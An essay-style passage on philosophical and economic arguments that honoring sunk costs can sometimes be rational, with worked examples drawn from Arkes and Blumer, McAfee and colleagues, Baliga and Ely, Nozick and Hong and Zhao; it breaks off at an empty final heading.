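# When honoring sunk costs is rational: philosophical and economic defenses

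## What a sunk cost is, and the argument for ignoring it

A sunk cost is a cost already incurred that no available choice can recover. Economics students learn early that letting such a cost influence a decision is an error, called the sunk cost fallacy. Since the late 1980s, some economists and philosophers have argued that doing so is sometimes rational.

Suppose someone pays $100 for a ticket to *La Traviata* that she can't return or resell. On the night of the performance, she would rather stay home. The $100 is a sunk cost because she can't recover it whether or not she goes. If she had found the ticket in the street, she would stay home, but she goes because she paid for it. The philosopher Robert Nozick calls this "honoring" a sunk cost, a term that leaves open whether she is making a mistake.

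The example comes from the philosopher Ryan Doody's *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), which uses the comparison with the found ticket to define honoring sunk costs. In his definition, a person honors sunk costs if she chooses one option over another but, all else equal, would have chosen the other if she had not sunk the cost.

The words "all else equal" matter because a past payment can change what someone does without his honoring a sunk cost. Suppose another ticket holder paid $100 and still looks forward to the opera. Without the ticket, he would have to pay $1,000 at the door, so he would stay home. His past payment therefore determines whether he goes, but nobody would accuse him of a fallacy, since he is going because the opera now costs him nothing more. The right comparison is with a situation in which he has the same valid ticket but didn't pay for it. He would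 still go, so he is not honoring a sunk cost.

It is not always clear what to keep fixed in the imagined case. If a person reliably feels guilty about unused tickets, but only when she has paid for them, it is hard to know whether the imagined case should include the guilt. Doody raises this difficulty but does not fully settle it, and much of the dispute depends on it.

Under this definition, sunk costs can make someone either more or less willing to complete a project. People usually have in mind the Concorde effect, named after the Anglo-French supersonic jet, in which someone is more willing to complete a project the more she has sunk in it. In the pro-rata effect, a label that goes back to the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely, someone is less willing to complete a project the more she has sunk in it. For example, a man buys an old house to renovate and resell, and then the market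 falls so far that no sale will cover his total outlay. He sells the house as it stands, although he would have finished the work had it been a gift.

### The argument

The textbook rule, also called the sunk cost doctrine, is that a choice should depend only on future costs and benefits.

1. A sunk cost is the same whichever of the available options a person takes.
2. Whatever is the same under every option cannot favor one option over another.
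3. So a sunk cost should not affect the choice.

The cost of the ticket cancels out when the ticket holder compares going to the opera with staying home. Suppose an evening at the opera is now worth $30 to the ticket holder and an evening at home is worth $50.

| | She paid $100 for the ticket | She found the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go | 30 − 100 = −70 | 30 |
| Stay home | 50 − 100 = −50 | 50 |
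| Advantage of staying | 20 | 20 |

Paying for the ticket makes her $100 worse off whether she goes to the opera or stays home, so it does not change the difference between the two options. This is true only of the part of a cost that cannot be recovered. If the box office would take the ticket back for $40, only $60 would be sunk, and the advantage of staying home would rise from $20 to $60. The $100 also mattered when she was deciding whether to buy the ticket, because she could still keep the money. If she expected the opera to be worth $170 to her at that point, buying the ticket made sense, because its expected net value was $170 − $100 = $70, compared with $50 for a night at home.

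A sunk cost also drops out of the decision about how much to use something. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) describes a buyer who has paid a price *p* and must choose how long, *t*, to spend using what she bought. She wants to maximize *f(t) − p − c(t)*, where *f* is the benefit of use and *c* is the value of the time and trouble it takes. At the best *t*, the benefit of a little more use equals the value of the extra time and trouble, *f′(t) = c′(t)*, and *p* does not appear in that condition. Suppose a theater subscriber values the first play of the season at $16, the next at $12, then $8, then $4, and puts the trouble of each evening out at $6. She should see three plays. She ends up $3 ahead if she paid $15 for the season and $10 ahead if she paid $8, but in either case seeing two or four plays would leave her $2 worse off.

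These sums reflect a more general principle, separability, which requires a person to choose as she would if the decision problem began at that moment. Decision theorists draw a problem that unfolds over time as a tree, with a fork at each point of choice. The opera story has one fork at the ticket office and another on the night. Under separability, the ticket holder should ignore the part of the tree before tonight's fork and choose as she would if the rest were the whole problem, taking into account whatever she now knows and owns. Someone who stays in with a found ticket but goes with a bought one, everything else being the same, is choosing differently in two problems that look identical from tonight onward. This is why Doody takes honoring sunk costs to be, at least apparently, a violation of separability.

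### Do people break the rule?

The standard evidence comes from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, by the psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985). They studied the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at the Ohio University theater. The seller randomly charged each buyer the normal $15 or gave them $2 or $7 off, describing the discount as a promotion. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. By the reasoning about the subscriber above, the three averages should have been about equal. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

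In the most quoted result, Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a plane with the same feature that was faster and cheaper to run. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the research funds, 41 students (85%) said yes. Another 60 students read that an employee had proposed using the last $1 million of research money to start such a plane when the rival's plane was already on the market. Only 10 of them (17%) agreed.

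Perhaps the second group suspected that a $1 million plane would be shoddy. To check, the researchers ran that version again with a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 said yes. The check is weaker than it looks, because raising the amount still to be spent tenfold gives the company a good forward-looking reason to be more cautious. Arkes and Blumer conceded that their more complex stories left room for other explanations, but one of their simpler questions avoids this problem. Students imagined holding a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another on the same weekend, neither of them returnable, and expecting to enjoy the $50 trip more. Even so, 33 of 61 chose the $100 trip. The researchers argued that people hate to appear wasteful, and that stopping means admitting the money was wasted. Having taken economics courses made no difference.

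Later experiments support the effect, but less firmly than its fame suggests, and its size varies widely with the design. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, asked 502 people whether they would go to a game in bad weather; 32% would go if they had paid $40 for the tickets, and 14% if friends had given them the tickets. With real stakes, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) found that 23% of people kept a lottery they had worked for when offered a better one, compared with 7% of those who had been given theirs. Yet Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk cost bias in a two-stage investment task. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues object that a higher price in the 1985 theater study could have signaled better plays. In their own test of 1,806 people, they drew the price at random after the purchase,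 from a range the buyers knew. Charging $2 more kept people at a 14-minute task for only about a minute longer.

In the newest test, *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) report a clear sunk cost effect for mental effort. In samples of 36 and 89, people were more willing to do a demanding sum to advance a project if they had already done one for it. But they had also spent more time on the project by then, and the design cannot fully separate effort from time. There may not be a single sunk cost effect to measure. In *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, Białek and Biesiada (2025) gave the same people the classic scenarios and found that their answers correlated only weakly from one to another. That would happen if different scenarios prompted different motives, some of which could be sensible and others not.

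### Where the argument can be resisted

Nobody disputes that the sunk amount cancels out when options are compared, since by definition it is the same under every option. But *having spent* the money may change other costs and benefits, which may differ between options.

A sunk cost may alter what a person believes about the future. Arkes and Blumer asked further groups of students to estimate the radar-proof plane's chance of financial success. Those told of the earlier investment gave an average estimate of 41%, compared with 34% for the others. Arkes and Blumer considered the higher estimate inflated, but could not tell whether it caused the wish to continue or resulted from it. If such a belief were well founded, however, acting on it would be ordinary forward-looking reasoning.

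Past spending also leaves less money for other options. If the ticket holder would rather have a $60 dinner tonight, the $100 she paid for the ticket may have left her unable to afford it, and the opera is then her best remaining option. Arkes and Blumer considered this effect for their theatergoers and reasonably dismissed it, since a $2 discount came to about six cents a week. The effect matters much more for a firm that has used up most of its capital.

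Her choice tonight can also have future consequences. If friends or business partners watch whether she finishes what she pays for, dropping it would hurt her reputation with them. She also has a reason to go if going makes her more likely to keep to her next plan.

Finally, the outcomes themselves may differ in value. The table above assumes that an evening at the opera is worth $30 to her whether she bought the ticket or found it, but she may not value the two equally. Doody argues that going on a ticket one has paid for and going on a ticket one has found are different outcomes, which a person may rank differently. Her behavior with a found ticket therefore need not show that she acts against her own preference when she uses one she bought. Doody suggests that going helps her hide, from others and from herself, that things did not turn out as she hoped. This reply is not enough on its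 own, since one can excuse any behavior by supposing a desire that fits it. Someone who wants to poke herself in the eye has, in a thin sense, a reason to do it. A defender of honoring sunk costs must also show that a reasonable person could care about the difference between the two outcomes.

Even a successful defense of this kind may not show that a cost's being sunk is itself a reason to act. Doody imagines a world in which opera tickets explode if nobody uses them. A ticket holder's past purchase is relevant to whether she should go, but her reason for going is to stay alive. If the tickets didn't explode and everything else were the same, she would stay home. An economist who holds the sunk cost doctrine can agree, because an explosion is a future cost. The economist can also accept that past spending teaches people things, leaves them with less money and affects their reputations, since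 these are all features of their present situation. The doctrine only rules out giving the cost any further weight once those features are taken into account.

People probably do not often give a sunk cost such weight. Nobody burns down a house to get some use out of the fire insurance. A camper who rents an expensive raincoat and then has three days of sunshine feels no urge to wear it, although the rental fee is as unrecoverable as the price of an opera ticket. So being sunk is not enough to produce the pull, which must also depend on something about the connection between the cost and the project. With the exploding ticket, this further factor is easy to separate from the cost by removing the bomb. The separation is much harder when a person wants her $100 not to have gone for nothing, because without the cost her wish would not be about anything.

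## Past spending as information and as a limit on what remains

Someone halfway through a project has learned that what she has spent so far was not enough to finish it. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it can be rational to let past spending affect one's next decision because of this knowledge, limits on money and time, or concern for one's reputation.

### Failure as evidence

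The argument from information concerns projects whose total cost nobody knows in advance, such as drilling for oil or developing a drug. If a project is still unfinished after $5 million, the owner learns that it requires more than $5 million in total, and she should revise her estimate of what it still needs. Whether she should revise it up or down depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the next unit of effort completes an unfinished project. If *f(n)* is the chance that a project needs exactly *n* attempts and *S(n)* is the chance that it needs at least *n*, the hazard rate at attempt *n* is *f(n)/S(n)*.

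Three invented games illustrate how the hazard rate can move. In each, the prize is worth 80 and every attempt costs 10.

A prize worth 80 is in one of ten closed boxes, and each box costs 10 to open. Someone who opens boxes until she finds the prize will open 5.5 on average, so the search is worth 80 − 55 = 25 at the start. After five empty boxes, she expects to open only three more, so continuing the search is worth 80 − 30 = 50.

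Each spin of the spinner has a 1/5 chance of winning, whatever happened before. A player needs five spins on average to win, so the expected value of playing is 80 − 50 = 30, both at the start and after any number of failures.

Suppose opening a lock is worth 80 and each attempt to pick it costs 10. There is a 50% chance that the lock is jammed for good. If it isn't, each attempt succeeds half the time. The first attempt therefore has a 1/4 chance of success and brings in 20 on average. If it fails, the chance that the lock can open falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the second attempt has a 1/6 chance of success and brings in about 13 on average. After two failures, the chance that the lock can open is 1/5. A third attempt would bring in only 8 on average, which is less than it costs, so it is time to stop.

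The table gives the value of continuing, allowing for the right to stop later.

| Failures so far | Sunk cost | Boxes | Spinner | Lock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 0 (stop) |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 (stop) |

In a 2007 draft quoted at length in the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and his coauthors conclude that the size of a sunk investment is certain to be irrelevant only in the "rather special case" of an exactly constant hazard rate, as with the spinner. When the hazard rate varies, past spending can change the right decision, but it doesn't always. The box-opener in the table, for example, should keep going at every stage. If the prize were worth only 50, she should refuse to start, because the search would cost 55 on average. But if she had already opened five empty boxes, she should carry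 on, because the rest of the search would cost only 30 on average, leaving an expected gain of 20.

She has reason to continue because the first five boxes were empty, not because she paid to open them, so her choice only looks like the Concorde effect. If those boxes had cost her 20 each, her sunk cost would be twice as large, but the value of continuing would be the same. She would have just as much reason to open the sixth box if a stranger had opened the first five at his own expense while she watched. Her past spending matters only as a record of how many boxes were empty, so she is not honoring a sunk cost once "all else equal" includes her beliefs.

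McAfee and his coauthors think that a greater investment usually means that success is closer. This is plausible for a tunnel, where each meter dug leaves one less to dig, but less so for exploration. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, cite a 1990 survey in which Garland, Sandefur and Rogers asked petroleum geologists whether to continue exploring after one to four dry wells. The geologists were less willing to continue after more dry wells, apparently because each one made success seem less likely.

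Biologists have also had to separate past investment from future need in animals. In 1972, Robert Trivers proposed that parents favor the offspring in which they have invested more. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that older offspring are a better investment because they need less further care. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a test by Maestripieri and Alleva, who put a male intruder near mother mice on the eighth day of nursing. Some mothers had raised four pups from the start, while others had raised eight until the researchers removed four a few hours before the test. The two groups defended their litters equally hard, and mothers who still had eight pups fought harder than either. The essay also cites four studies of people in which being close to completion had more influence than the amount sunk. Arkes and Blumer's question about the radar-proof plane mixed the two, since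 the students who heard about the earlier spending also heard that the project was 90% complete.

### When a large loss favors continuing

McAfee and his coauthors add that a large loss can itself be a reason to go on, because of option value, the value of being free to continue without being obliged to. Someone with an option can take the good outcomes and reject the bad ones, so options are generally worth more when the possible outcomes vary more. A loss much larger than expected suggests that the outcomes vary widely, and so that the option to continue is worth more.

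Suppose a firm can pay 10 for another round of development, after which it will learn what its product would earn and can launch or drop it. If the product is equally likely to earn 5 or −5, the round is not worth paying for, because launching only in the good case brings in 2.5 on average. If the product is equally likely to earn 40 or −40, the same policy brings in 20 on average. The possible earnings average zero in both cases, but only the more volatile product is worth another round. The firm may learn that its product is volatile from a surprising earlier loss.

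However, a startling loss normally lowers the expected average as well. If it lowered both of the volatile product's figures by more than 20, the next round would no longer be worth its price. McAfee and his coauthors are therefore right to claim only that such a loss will "often" raise option value.

Option value can just as easily favor starting a project and then quitting. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, imagines a project that pays $2.8 and needs a first phase costing $1. There is a 50% chance that this phase will finish the project and a 50% chance that it will need another $4. The expected total cost is $3, so the project appears to lose money. But the firm can stop if the project needs the second phase, which makes the project worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = $0.4. The firm should therefore spend the first dollar and write it off if the project needs more.

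Past spending is informative in this example because the firm can find out how hard the work is only by doing it. Other costs, such as the price of labor, change even if the firm doesn't invest. In another of Pindyck's examples, a project that pays $3.2 costs $3 now and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, and the firm can learn which by waiting, without spending anything. Investing now earns $0.2, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls earns 0.5 × 1.2 = $0.6 on average.

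Pindyck's general rule is to keep investing as long as the expected cost of *completing* the project is below a critical level. Uncertainty that only investing can resolve raises that level. The rule does not include the amount already spent, which matters only if it changes the estimate of the remaining cost.

### Less money and less time

Past spending can also limit what a person can still do. Suppose a firm that started with 100 and cannot borrow has spent 70 on project A. Finishing A will cost another 25 and bring in 40, for a gain of 15. Project B would cost 80 and bring in 120, for a gain of 40. If the firm still had 100, it could not afford both and should abandon A for B. Since it has only 30 left, it cannot afford B and should finish A.

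A shortage of time has a similar effect. McAfee and his coauthors point out in the 2007 draft that as time runs down, people have less of it in which to recover the cost of trying something new. Suppose a baker who earns $50,000 a year could retrain as an electrician for $60,000 and then earn $65,000 a year. If she is 55 and will retire at 65, retraining gains her 10 × 15,000 − 60,000 = $90,000. If she is 62, it loses her $15,000. Switching pays only if she has more than four years left to work, so at 62 she has a financial reason to remain a baker, though an observer may think she is staying because of the years she has already put in.

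These are good reasons to continue, but again they do not depend on where the money or time went. If a thief had taken the firm's 70 and someone had given it a half-finished project A, the firm should still finish A. If a benefactor replaced the 70, the firm should switch to B, even though its sunk cost would be the same.

### An investor who forgets

In Baliga and Ely's theory, people use past spending to recover something they once knew about the project, rather than to learn something new as in the accounts discussed so far.

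In their model, a project has two stages. An investor first learns the project's expected value, *X*, and the cost of starting it, *c₁*. If he starts, he later learns the cost of completing it, *c₂*, which is unrelated to the other two. Completing the project leaves him with *X − c₁ − c₂*, and abandoning it leaves him with *−c₁*. If he remembers *X*, he should complete the project whenever *c₂* is at most *X*, so *c₁* doesn't affect his decision, as in the textbook argument.

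Now suppose he remembers *c₁* but has forgotten *X*. Baliga and Ely think this is common because actions leave better traces than motives do. A property developer has receipts for what he has spent on an apartment block but only memories of why he expected it to pay. A PhD student has no written record of his reasons for starting, but he knows very well that he has spent five years on it. Such a person must replace *X* with his best estimate of it, and he has one useful clue, which is that he once thought the project worth starting at a cost of *c₁*. He should therefore complete it if

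*c₂ ≤ E(X | he started the project at cost c₁)*,

where the right-hand side is the average value of the projects he would have started at that cost.

If *X* and *c₁* are independent, this rule produces the Concorde effect. Call the highest completion cost he will accept *k*, and let *F(k)* be the chance that *c₂* turns out to be no higher than that. Starting a project then brings in *F(k) × [X − E(c₂ | c₂ ≤ k)]* on average and costs *c₁*, so he should start only if *X* is at least

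*m = c₁/F(k) + E(c₂ | c₂ ≤ k)*.

*k* should equal *E(X | X ≥ m)*, the average value of the projects he starts. A higher *c₁* makes him choosier, which raises *m* and therefore raises both this average and *k*. The argument is still incomplete, because *m* and *k* depend on each other and more than one pair may fit. Baliga and Ely complete it by noting that a rise in *c₁* lowers the payoff most for policies that start the most projects, so it can never make a lower *m* the best choice.

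Suppose *X* and *c₂* are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. If starting costs $3,500, solving the two equations gives *m* = $40,000 and *k* = $70,000. If starting costs $16,000, they give *m* = $60,000 and *k* = $80,000. At that starting cost, a project worth $60,000 just breaks even, because he will complete it 80% of the time at an average completion cost of $40,000, and 0.8 × (60,000 − 40,000) = 16,000. If he has started one project at each cost, both are really worth $75,000, and each needs another $78,000, he will finish the one that cost $16,000 to start and abandon the other. Finishing it loses him $3,000, but given what he remembers, he can't do better on average.

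The effect weakens or reverses if a high *c₁* tends to go with a low *X*, for example because a building with expensive foundations may also be expensive to maintain. A high sunk cost then suggests both that he was choosy and that the project is less profitable. The lower profitability pushes him toward quitting, which is the pro-rata effect. If, in the illustration, projects costing $16,000 to start are never worth more than $75,000, he should accept a completion cost of only about $66,000, compared with $70,000 for the project that was cheap to start. Baliga and Ely work out an example with different distributions in which the pro-rata effect is stronger when starting costs are low and the Concorde effect is stronger when they are high.

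The investor can also be an organization whose managers change. When Lou Gerstner took over IBM from John Akers in 1993, he wanted to carry out his predecessor's restructuring plan before trying anything else. Baliga and Ely suggest, speculatively, that the plan reflected information that IBM lost when Akers left. Gerstner had not made the original decisions, so this reason for continuing doesn't depend on honoring one's own past choices. A high starting cost is useful to him, or to the forgetful developer, only as evidence that whoever started the project thought well of it, and it provides no such evidence if that person started projects on a whim.

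The same reasoning complicates the study of other people's behavior, because a researcher who doesn't know how much someone values a project is much like an investor who has forgotten. People who pay more to start a project tend to value it more, so they will finish more often even if they ignore sunk costs. Baliga and Ely (2009), in a draft of *Mnemonomics*, raise this problem for Arkes and Blumer's theater study. Even with random prices, an early buyer who got a discount could have told a friend, who then came hoping for a discount too and cared less about the plays.

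### Testing the memory theory

To test their theory, Baliga and Ely gave 100 MBA students 20 projects each. Each project was worth 7 or 12 points, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to complete, with equal chances. The screen showed two numbers, each 7 or 12, and highlighted the project's true value. The students decided whether to start each of the 20 projects before deciding whether to complete any of them. When they returned to a project, the screen showed the same two numbers without the highlighting, so they could know the value only by remembering it, unless the two numbers were the same.

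She could also have worked out the project's value in some cases. A project worth 7 that costs 6 to start can at best break even, so nobody should start one. If she sees that she paid 6, she can infer that the project is worth 12 and should complete it even for 10. If she paid 1, the project could be worth either amount. Its average value is 9.5, so she should not pay 10 to complete it.

When completing cost 10, the students' completion rates were as follows.

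| | Sunk cost of 1 | Sunk cost of 6 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value known to be 12 | 90% | 58% | −33 points |
| Limited memory | 34% | 43% | +9 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The 9-point rise is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18). Baliga and Ely rely mainly on the contrast between the two rows, a highly significant swing of 41 points. They also looked separately at students who had always completed projects they knew to be worth 12. With limited memory, these students completed 25 of 78 projects after a low sunk cost and 21 of 44 after a high one (p = 0.059).

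The 41-point figure probably overstates the effect of forgetting. It assumes that this effect had to offset a background bias, measured by the 33-point drop. But Baliga and Ely describe that bias as adding the sunk cost to the cost of completion. A student who does this for a project worth 12 compares that value with a total of 11 or 16, so she completes the project only when the sunk cost is low. If she has forgotten the value and estimates it at 9.5, both totals exceed her estimate and she quits either way. The bias then causes no drop for forgetting to offset, so the 9 points are the better measure of forgetting's effect.

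The first row is a bigger problem for the theory, which predicted no sunk cost effect when students knew the value. A student who had paid 6 for a project worth 12 would end the round with −4 if she completed it and −6 if she didn't, and in 42% of these cases students chose not to complete it. Negrini and colleagues later found a similar reverse effect in their two-stage investment task, where people were less likely to continue after a larger initial investment. They suggest that people may be averse to losses, or averse to risk while considering each investment in isolation. Neither explanation fits the MBA students well, since completing the project was certain to gain them 2 points and so reduce their loss.

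Baliga and Ely explain their results by proposing that people use rules of thumb suited to the situations they usually meet. Outside the laboratory, a large early cost often signals an overrun, so people are wary of it by default. On their account, people who face the unfamiliar memory problem look for another rule and settle on one that favors projects with high sunk costs. This could be true, but it interprets results that the formal model did not predict, and because it includes two opposing rules, it could have explained a result in either direction. Baliga and Ely acknowledge that it goes well beyond their model and that further experiments are needed to establish which rules people use and when they switch.

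Even if the theory is right about people who forget, they can easily write things down. The developer could file his forecast with his receipts. If he later finds that he expected the block to be worth $75,000, he should compare that figure with the cost of completion, and he learns nothing more from what he spent on the foundations. Few records are that good, and Baliga and Ely show that even a vague memory of the starting cost is of some use to anyone who does not remember the value perfectly. But the better the record, the less weight the starting cost deserves, and a poor memory does not justify giving it just as much weight when the forecast is at hand.

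## Sunk costs as commitment devices and as signals to others

The investor in Baliga and Ely's theory forgets why he started, but many people remember their reasons and still want to quit when it is time to act. Nozick argued in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) that a tendency to honor sunk costs can help such people do what they think best. He reused these lectures in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993).

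### Paying in advance

Nozick starts from the psychologist George Ainslie's theory of temptation. People give less weight to more distant rewards, and the weight can rise so steeply as a reward gets close that a small, immediate one briefly looks better than a larger, later one. A woman may look forward to Friday's concert all week, prefer the sofa on Friday evening, and wish on Saturday that she had gone. Nozick favors going to the concert because she prefers it most of the time, both before and after Friday evening. He offers this only as a rule of thumb. If she preferred the sofa most of the time, it would be less clear that she should resist it.

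To remedy this, she buys tickets weeks ahead, even though she knows the box office will still have seats on the night. Because she hates to waste money, she will go to more concerts than she would if she decided each evening whether to go.

Suppose, for example, that a gym session takes a member 6 units of effort and later brings her benefits worth 8. When deciding whether to go, she counts later benefits at half their value, so the session seems worth 4 − 6 = −2 and she stays home. If she has paid a fee and has an aversion of 3 to wasting it, the balance becomes +1 and she goes. On a day when she is sick, the session takes 9 units of effort, which is more than the full benefit of 8, so she is right to stay home.

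| | Ordinary day | Sick day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full value of going | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| How it looks on the day | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 9 = −5 |
| With an aversion of 3 | +1 (goes) | −2 (stays home) |
| With an aversion of 6 | +4 (goes) | +1 (goes) |

Any aversion between 2 and 5 gets her to the gym on ordinary days and lets her stay home when she is sick. An aversion of 6 makes her go even when she is sick, but it may still be better than none. If she is sick on 3 of 30 planned days, an aversion of 3 gains her 27 × 2 = 54 at full value, before the fee, and an aversion of 6 gains her 54 − 3 = 51. With no aversion, she never goes and gains nothing. Leaving the fee aside, an aversion of 6 is worse than none only if she is sick on more than 20 of the 30 days.

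Nozick imagines a pill that would stop people from ever honoring sunk costs. He argues that whether to take it depends on how often the tendency helps or hurts and how much is at stake each time. By that test, even the gym member with an aversion of 6 should normally refuse the pill.

### Steele's objections

David Ramsay Steele replied in 1996 that Nozick's example does not depend on sunk costs. According to Walton's *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* (2002), Steele pointed out that buying a ticket early changes the decision the buyer will face later. On the night, she no longer has to pay to get in, which is a good forward-looking reason to go.

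This is true of many ticket holders, including the man in the earlier example who would otherwise have had to pay $1,000 at the door. But Nozick described someone who would rather stay home even when going costs her no more money, so the price she has avoided cannot explain why she goes.

Walton raises a similar doubt about a woman who buys a $2,000 treadmill to make herself exercise. With the machine at home, she no longer has to drive to a gym or run in the cold. Part of Steele's case also seems to rest on convenience, since buying a ticket early saves standing in line. But a treadmill won in a raffle would be just as convenient, so if she would use it less, convenience is not the whole explanation. Neither of Steele's points explains why Arkes and Blumer's full-price subscribers went to more plays early in the season than those who got a discount, unless the price changed what subscribers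 expected of the plays.

### Useful tendencies and mistaken acts

A more serious limitation of Nozick's argument is that a tendency can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are mistakes. The gym member with an aversion of 6 is 51 better off over the month, but she loses 1 when she goes on a sick day. She would do better to stay home that day if she could do so without weakening the tendency.

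On an ordinary day she is right to go, but not because of the fee. The session is worth 8 and costs 6, and it would be just as worthwhile if a friend had paid for her membership. The fee works like an alarm clock, which gets people out of bed without being their reason for going to work. Nozick says only that *if* the tendency is irrational, people can rationally use it to check another irrationality. That argument justifies buying tickets early and refusing the pill, but it does not show that "I paid for this" is a good reason for her to leave the house.

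Nozick has a further argument, about personal rules such as "never smoke another cigarette." Someone who breaks a rule after putting great effort into keeping it can hardly expect to do better with a new one, so her past effort gives her a reason to keep the old rule. Suppose a rule with 200 smoke-free days behind it has a 90% chance of surviving the next temptation, while a new rule would have only a 50% chance. She then has a strong reason not to smoke today. Nozick denies that this is ordinary forward-looking reasoning, because the chances differ only if she is known to honor sunk costs. But even if he is right about why they differ, an economist can tell her to take the difference into account like any other fact about her future behavior.

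Perhaps a rational person can stick to a good plan after her preferences have turned against it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines whether it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating that sometimes requires choosing against one's preferences. If it is, the gym member may be right to go because she resolved to. But she could have made the same resolution about a free membership, so this reason for going doesn't depend on what she paid. Discussing his blog post *Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004) says that many philosophers recommend choosing a course and sticking to it, but few recommend using sunk costs to decide later.

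Punishment shows the same gap between policy and act. Reducing Suffering's *sunk cost fallacy as a punishment mechanism* compares honoring sunk costs to punishing crimes, which cannot undo past crimes but discourages future ones. Someone who makes herself eat every bad meal she orders may learn to order more carefully. If so, she has a forward-looking reason to finish tonight's dinner, though she could probably learn the same lesson from a few bites.

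### A costly message to a later self

Nozick takes the tendency to honor sunk costs as given. Hong, Huang and Zhao try to explain where it comes from in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (2019). An earlier version of the paper, *Sunk Cost as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Hong and Zhao, 2015), sets out the central model.

A person has already started a project that will pay *V* if it succeeds. She learns her chance of success, *θ*, and can then take a visible and costly step that does nothing for the project itself. Hong and Zhao's examples include a gangster's painful tattoos and the drafts of love letters. Later, she remembers the step but has forgotten *θ*. She learns the cost of continuing, *k*, and continues if

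*k ≤ β × θ̂ × V*,

where *θ̂* is her estimate of *θ* in light of the step she took, and *β* is the weight she now gives to later benefits. For the gym member, *β* was 1/2.

Her earlier self wants her to continue whenever *k* is at most *θV*. By that standard she will quit too often, so her earlier self would like her to be overconfident. This matters for the objection that forgetful investors should write things down. A note promising that the project will go well is no use to her, because her earlier self would have had a motive to write it even if the prospects were poor. She needs a message that would have been worth sending only if it was true.

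Suppose *V* is 100, *β* is 1/2, and *k* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The chance of success is either 80% or 40%. If she later believes it is 80%, she will pay up to 40 to continue, and if she believes it is 40%, she will pay only up to 20. Her belief therefore affects whether she continues when *k* is between 20 and 40. This happens 20% of the time, and the average cost in that range is 30.

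If the chance is really 40%, continuing in those cases gains 40 − 30 = 10 on average. The earlier self counts later gains at half their value, so misleading her later self is worth 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1 to her. If the chance is really 80%, being believed is worth 0.2 × 50 × 0.5 = 5. A step with a burden slightly greater than 1 is therefore worth taking only if the prospects are good. When she later sees the tattoo or the letters, she can correctly infer that her prospects were good. In the model, such steps are also less unpleasant for people with better prospects, which makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

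When *θ* can take many values, Hong and Zhao find that she is more likely to continue if the step she took was more costly. The effect disappears if she has no bias toward the present, because her earlier self then has no reason to mislead her and a free note would be enough. The 2019 paper adds that when the bias is mild, sunk costs can help a person's earlier and later selves coordinate. It also reports a laboratory experiment with results consistent with the theory.

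But as in Baliga and Ely's theory, the cost matters as evidence. If someone had tattooed the gangster against his will, he could infer nothing about his prospects from the tattoo. Hong and Zhao note that this fits the observation that people consider costs they chose to incur and disregard accidental ones. The model also applies poorly to the gym member, who paid her fee before she knew how well exercise suited her. It explains why a person might rationally respond to some past sacrifices, but only if that person doesn't remember *θ*.

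### Convincing other people

A known tendency to honor sunk costs can also influence other people. The Prindle Institute (2022) imagines a friend who doubts that you will come to a concert. If he knows that you hate wasting tickets, you can reassure him by showing him one you have bought. According to Nozick, the tendency could also discourage threats, since there is less point in threatening someone who will stick to a project even at a loss. He thinks this could be useful even if neither that person nor the people they deal with have any weakness of will.

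Sinking costs to impress others does not always involve honoring them. Walton describes a case from the social theorist Jon Elster in which an electronics firm buys equipment to convince a rival that it is serious about a market. Owning the equipment lets the firm produce more cheaply, and the rival should expect the firm to stay for that reason alone.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument about reputation from McAfee, Mialon and Mialon's 2007 draft. The argument concerns joint projects, where each person's willingness to invest depends on what the others will do. Suppose a supplier must spend 10 to adapt her workshop to a customer's new product. She will earn 18 if he finishes the product and nothing if he drops it. Halfway through, he will learn whether finishing would gain him 12 or lose him 2, and the two are equally likely. If she expects him to quit when finishing would lose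 him 2, she expects to earn only 9 from spending 10, so she turns him down. If he has a reputation for always finishing, she invests and gains 8, and he gains 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 2 = 5 on average.

When the bad case occurs, finishing costs him 2, but quitting could lose him future ventures worth 5 each. He therefore has a good reason to finish if he expects more ventures and if future partners will hear what he did. McAfee and his coauthors apply the argument to marriage, where a spouse who loses faith in the marriage's future invests less in it, which makes a breakup more likely. They suggest that it can be rational to choose a partner who will stay past the point where they would gain by leaving, and even to support laws that make divorce costly.

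On one view, a supplier can build a reputation for finishing work by acting as if he cares about sunk costs. A reputation for keeping promises might serve him equally well, and it would not depend on how much the customer had spent. In either case, he finishes for the sake of his future business, which the sunk cost doctrine allows him to consider.

### Who benefits from continuing

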